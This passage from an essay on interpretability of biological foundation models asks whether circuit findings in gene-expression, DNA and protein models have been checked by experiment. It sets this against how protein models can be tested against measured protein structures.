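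The experiment confirmed an association suggested by gene scores, which came from examining how a model uses its input. Interpretability can therefore help researchers find something worth testing. But the experiment tested whether patients' serum triggers a known set of genes, not whether one gene or process in that set acts on another. Repeating the search with plain expression levels instead of the scores would show how much the scores contributed.

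In its review of interpretability in biology, Anthropic describes a project closer to circuits. Markov Biosciences built networks of features from a gene-expression model and used them to identify possible drivers of cell fate. The validation relied on feature clusters and spatial patterns, and Anthropic mentions no laboratory test of the drivers.

No study appears to have made a prediction from an edge in a Geneformer or scGPT feature circuit and then run an experiment to test it. Kendiukhov's comparison with the K562 screen used existing measurements. Success with outputs and gene rankings can't replace such a test, because a model can predict well without having learned the underlying mechanism. Posner and colleagues cite work in which models trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' paths accurately but had not learned Newton's laws.

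### Protein models and measured structures

Researchers can check protein models against measured protein structures, a kind of test that expression models lack. X-ray crystallography and electron microscopy can measure where each part of a folded protein sits. If a model trained only on sequences links positions 20 and 85 of a protein, researchers can look up the distance between them in the measured structure, without relying on database annotations of the protein's function. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite studies in which interventions on such models revealed three-dimensional contacts between positions.

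Some structural checks are less independent. Anthropic's review describes features in Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, that respond to DNA encoding the spirals and sheets of folded proteins. The researchers compared those features with structures from AlphaFold 3, which are themselves predictions. Many protein features also get their names from Swiss-Prot, a curated database with gaps such as the missing Nudix box entry.

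Gene regulation has no single reference comparable to a protein's measured structure. A protein usually folds in much the same way wherever it is, but a transcription factor can control different genes in T cells and heart cells, and the same gene can respond differently an hour and a day after a knockdown. The closest equivalent would be a large set of knockdowns, followed over time in many cell types. Even then, researchers would need rescue experiments to establish which gene acts through which.
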